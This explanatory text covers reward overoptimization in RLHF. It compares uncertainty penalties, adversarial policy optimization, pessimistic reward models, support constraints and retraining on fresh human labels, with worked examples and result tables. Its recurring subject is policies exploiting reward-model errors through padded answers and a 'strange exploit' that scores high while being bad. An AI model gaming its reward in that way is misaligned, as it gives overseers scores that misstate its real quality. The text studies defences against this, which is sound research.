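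The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. A response with one unit of the first feature has U = 0.1b, while one with one unit of the second, rarer feature has U = 0.5b. Ten units of the first feature give U = 1.0b, so an extreme amount of a common feature also counts as unfamiliar.

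The formula doesn't catch every extrapolation error. In the earlier example, five members each extended a straight line from 200 words to 1,000, and their disagreement grew fivefold while their shared error grew from 0 to 8. If length is the only feature, U also grows fivefold. The derivation assumes an extremely wide network in which the true reward is nearly linear in e, so the bound doesn't cover a reward that stops rising at 200 words.

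In practice, U tracked the error better than a small ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies and proxies with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded responses every ten steps of PPO. U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, together roughly as large as the single proxy, did not rise steadily with that gap, and neither did the disagreement among five.

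A Bayesian last layer interprets nearly the same quantity differently. It treats φ as uncertain and updates a normal prior on the comparisons. If the updated distribution is approximately normal with covariance matrix Σ, a response's score has variance eᵀΣe. Under this approximation, the score is also normally distributed, which is the case where the variance penalty is exact. Hahami and colleagues note that computing the variance takes one pass through the reward model plus a multiplication whose compute grows with the square of the number of features.

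For the Bradley-Terry model, the usual approximation is

Σ⁻¹ = aI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over comparisons, dᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses, pᵢ is the predicted chance that the first one wins, and a sets the strength of the prior. The differences matter. If every answer in the data begins with a greeting, M treats greetings as thoroughly covered, although no comparison has tested whether people like them. The Bayesian version leaves the weight on greetings uncertain.

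Both versions take the features as given. If the features don't separate a padded answer from a detailed one, uncertainty about φ will not reveal the difference. More data also reduce the uncertainty in both versions without removing any bias that the annotators share. Suppose annotators choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. The standard error of that gap is about 0.04 after 2,500 such comparisons and about 0.006 after 100,000.

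### Adversarial policy optimization

AdvPO is the name that Zhang, Ton and colleagues give to their policy-level worst case over φ, with the annotators' preferred responses as references. The researchers trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies, using GPT-4 and human labelers as judges. These are AdvPO's wins and losses, with ties left out:

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
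|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models with a disagreement penalty | 43.0% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| U subtracted from each response's score | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses account for much of its advantage on summaries. Giving them to ordinary PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and AdvPO without them lost badly to the full method. The references are examples of what people liked, so they show the policy what good responses look like as well as providing a baseline for the reward.

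In the fourth row's comparison, AdvPO differs from the simpler penalty both in applying the worst case to the whole policy and in using references, so the result doesn't show that the policy-level version is better. In a separate, cleaner comparison, where neither policy used references, subtracting U from each response's score beat the ensemble's disagreement penalty by 39.5% to 31.0% on dialogue and 64% to 26% on summaries. The reward models in that comparison also differed in size, however.

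### Pessimism inside the reward model

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the score, a developer can change the reward model so that it no longer gives high scores without support from the data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes an ordinary reward model r to minimize

(average score of the responses r selects) − (average score of reference responses) + β · (prediction loss on the preference data)

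At each step, the starting policy generates 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Training lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, while the prediction loss keeps the reward model consistent with the annotators' choices. If the data don't support a high score, training can lower it with little increase in the prediction loss. Extrapolation errors are the clearest case. If the data contain no answers over 200 words, a reward model could stop rewarding length beyond that point without predicting any comparison less accurately.

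The method can even reduce a weak bias on familiar responses, unlike the penalties for unfamiliarity. Suppose every comparison pits an answer with jargon against one without it, and annotators choose jargon 54.4% of the time. All the selected responses contain jargon, but only half of the references do. If the prediction loss is an average over comparisons, the score gap g for jargon settles where

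σ(g) = 0.544 − 0.5/β

The experiments used β = 10, which gives 0.494. The gap drops from 0.18 to just below zero, and selection stops favoring jargon. For a bias with a win rate of 65.5%, the gap would shrink only from 0.64 to 0.43. But a real improvement that annotators chose 54.4% of the time would also lose its advantage, because the objective treats a weak bias and a weak but correct preference the same way.

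With 1-billion-parameter models, the resulting policies had these win rates against human-written summaries, according to a larger language model:

| Reward used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, PPO failed badly with the ordinary reward but worked well with the pessimistic one, at a KL divergence of 114. This is strong evidence that the pessimistic fine-tuning removed errors PPO would otherwise have exploited. It is weaker evidence of a better final policy, because the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, at a divergence of 9.2. The advantage was clearer in a test with film reviews, where the same classifier labeled the data and judged the results. The pessimistic reward reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

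### Staying within the supported region

Dai and colleagues change the value function, which estimates the future reward of choosing a particular token at a particular point in a response, and leave the reward unchanged. Their reward model keeps the output layer that predicts the next token, and they train it to predict the text in the preference data as well as to score responses. It can therefore estimate how probable each token would be in those data.

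Training gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the rest alone. In the theory, a token is supported if its probability is above zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so a practical version needs a cutoff above zero.

This design addresses a problem with reward penalties, which also change the scores of familiar responses and can lead to a worse policy than necessary. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version, each update improves the policy until it scores highest under the reward model among policies that use only supported tokens. In the experiments, unsupported tokens stayed rare throughout training.

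Reward models can still share errors on supported responses. On average, the proxy and gold model ranked about 24% of pairs differently even when the new response contained only supported tokens. Some of those pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, but others leave room for exploitation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and does not correct preferences the model learned wrongly. They also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

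### Familiar mistakes and good surprises

Most of these methods treat unfamiliarity as a sign of error, and the two can come apart. Suppose all five members of an ensemble give exactly the same score to each of four responses, and U measures how unfamiliar each response is:

| Response | True reward | Every member's score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, familiar answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Padded answer of a familiar kind | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
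| Strange exploit | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Original, excellent answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A disagreement penalty has no effect here, so the exploit still scores highest. Subtracting kU, a penalty for unfamiliarity, stops the exploit when k is above about 0.59, but then the padded answer scores highest. No value of k selects the plain answer or the excellent one. The padded answer always outscores the plain one because they are equally familiar, so the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount. Any k large enough to stop the exploit also puts the excellent answer below the padded one.

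The theory behind caution rules out this problem by assumption. Yu and colleagues represent responses by their features and assume that the reward model is exactly right in some directions of the feature space, which contain everything that matters to the true reward. All its errors then lie in the remaining directions, where a good predictor of familiar features should fail. This reasonably describes the strange exploit, but not the padded answer, whose error lies in features that the reward model has seen often.

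Other measures of distance share this weakness. Huang and colleagues' inference-time method limits how much more likely a response becomes than it was under the starting policy, so it also does little to prevent a common kind of padding. Yu and colleagues criticize that method for penalizing unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty is more selective, but it still isn't based on evidence about whether an unusual response is good.

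### New labels for new responses

Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses can help correct errors that all the ensemble's members share. Annotators choose the response that seems better to them, without relying on the members' scores, so their choices can contradict every member at once.

In the example, every member predicts that the exploit will beat the excellent answer 73% of the time. Annotators who followed the true rewards would choose the exploit only 5% of the time. In 30 comparisons, it would win once or twice instead of the predicted 22 times. The error is smaller for the padded answer, which the members predict will beat the plain answer 57% of the time, while the true rate is 35%. About 40 comparisons would detect that difference 80% of the time.

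New labels also work better than a penalty for answers that are good but unfamiliar. If people prefer such an answer, the reward models learn to score it highly with confidence, and the training data now cover similar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* similarly argues, in its discussion of online preference collection, that a developer who can collect new comparisons can make the data cover high-quality policies, instead of choosing only among policies that the old data cover.

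Retraining can't correct mistakes that the annotators also make. If the annotators overrate the padded answer by 0.9 too, they will choose it 57% of the time, as the members predict, and retraining on more labels will leave the error in place. Whether retraining helps therefore depends on the cause of the bias. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the annotators had shown no general preference for lists, so having them compare the policy's many lists would probably have corrected the reward models. The annotators did slightly prefer longer summaries. New labels could show whether they still liked summaries of twice the usual length, but not whether their original preference was justified. Testing that would take more careful raters or tasks with answers that can be checked.

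Wolf and colleagues tested this favorable case, and their policies overoptimized much less after four rounds of retraining. A gold model supplied every label and its score defined success, so the new labels couldn't share a mistake with the old ones. Slight overoptimization still remained. Each new reward model has its own errors, which the next policy can exploit.

The main obstacle to retraining is the resources it requires. Ramé and colleagues point out that it needs a continuous supply of human judgments as well as computation, whereas a penalty needs no new labels. Developers can reduce the number of judgments they need by choosing which responses people see. In Gleave and Irving's tests, choosing them by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and it would miss all four responses in the example. Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest selecting data with their uncertainty estimate,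 though they have not tested this. It would select the exploit and the excellent answer, which have high scores and high U, but developers would also need a random sample to catch the padded one.

Such a system could subtract a measure of unfamiliarity, α or U, when it chooses a response to show a user or sets a training reward, and add the same measure when it chooses responses for annotators.
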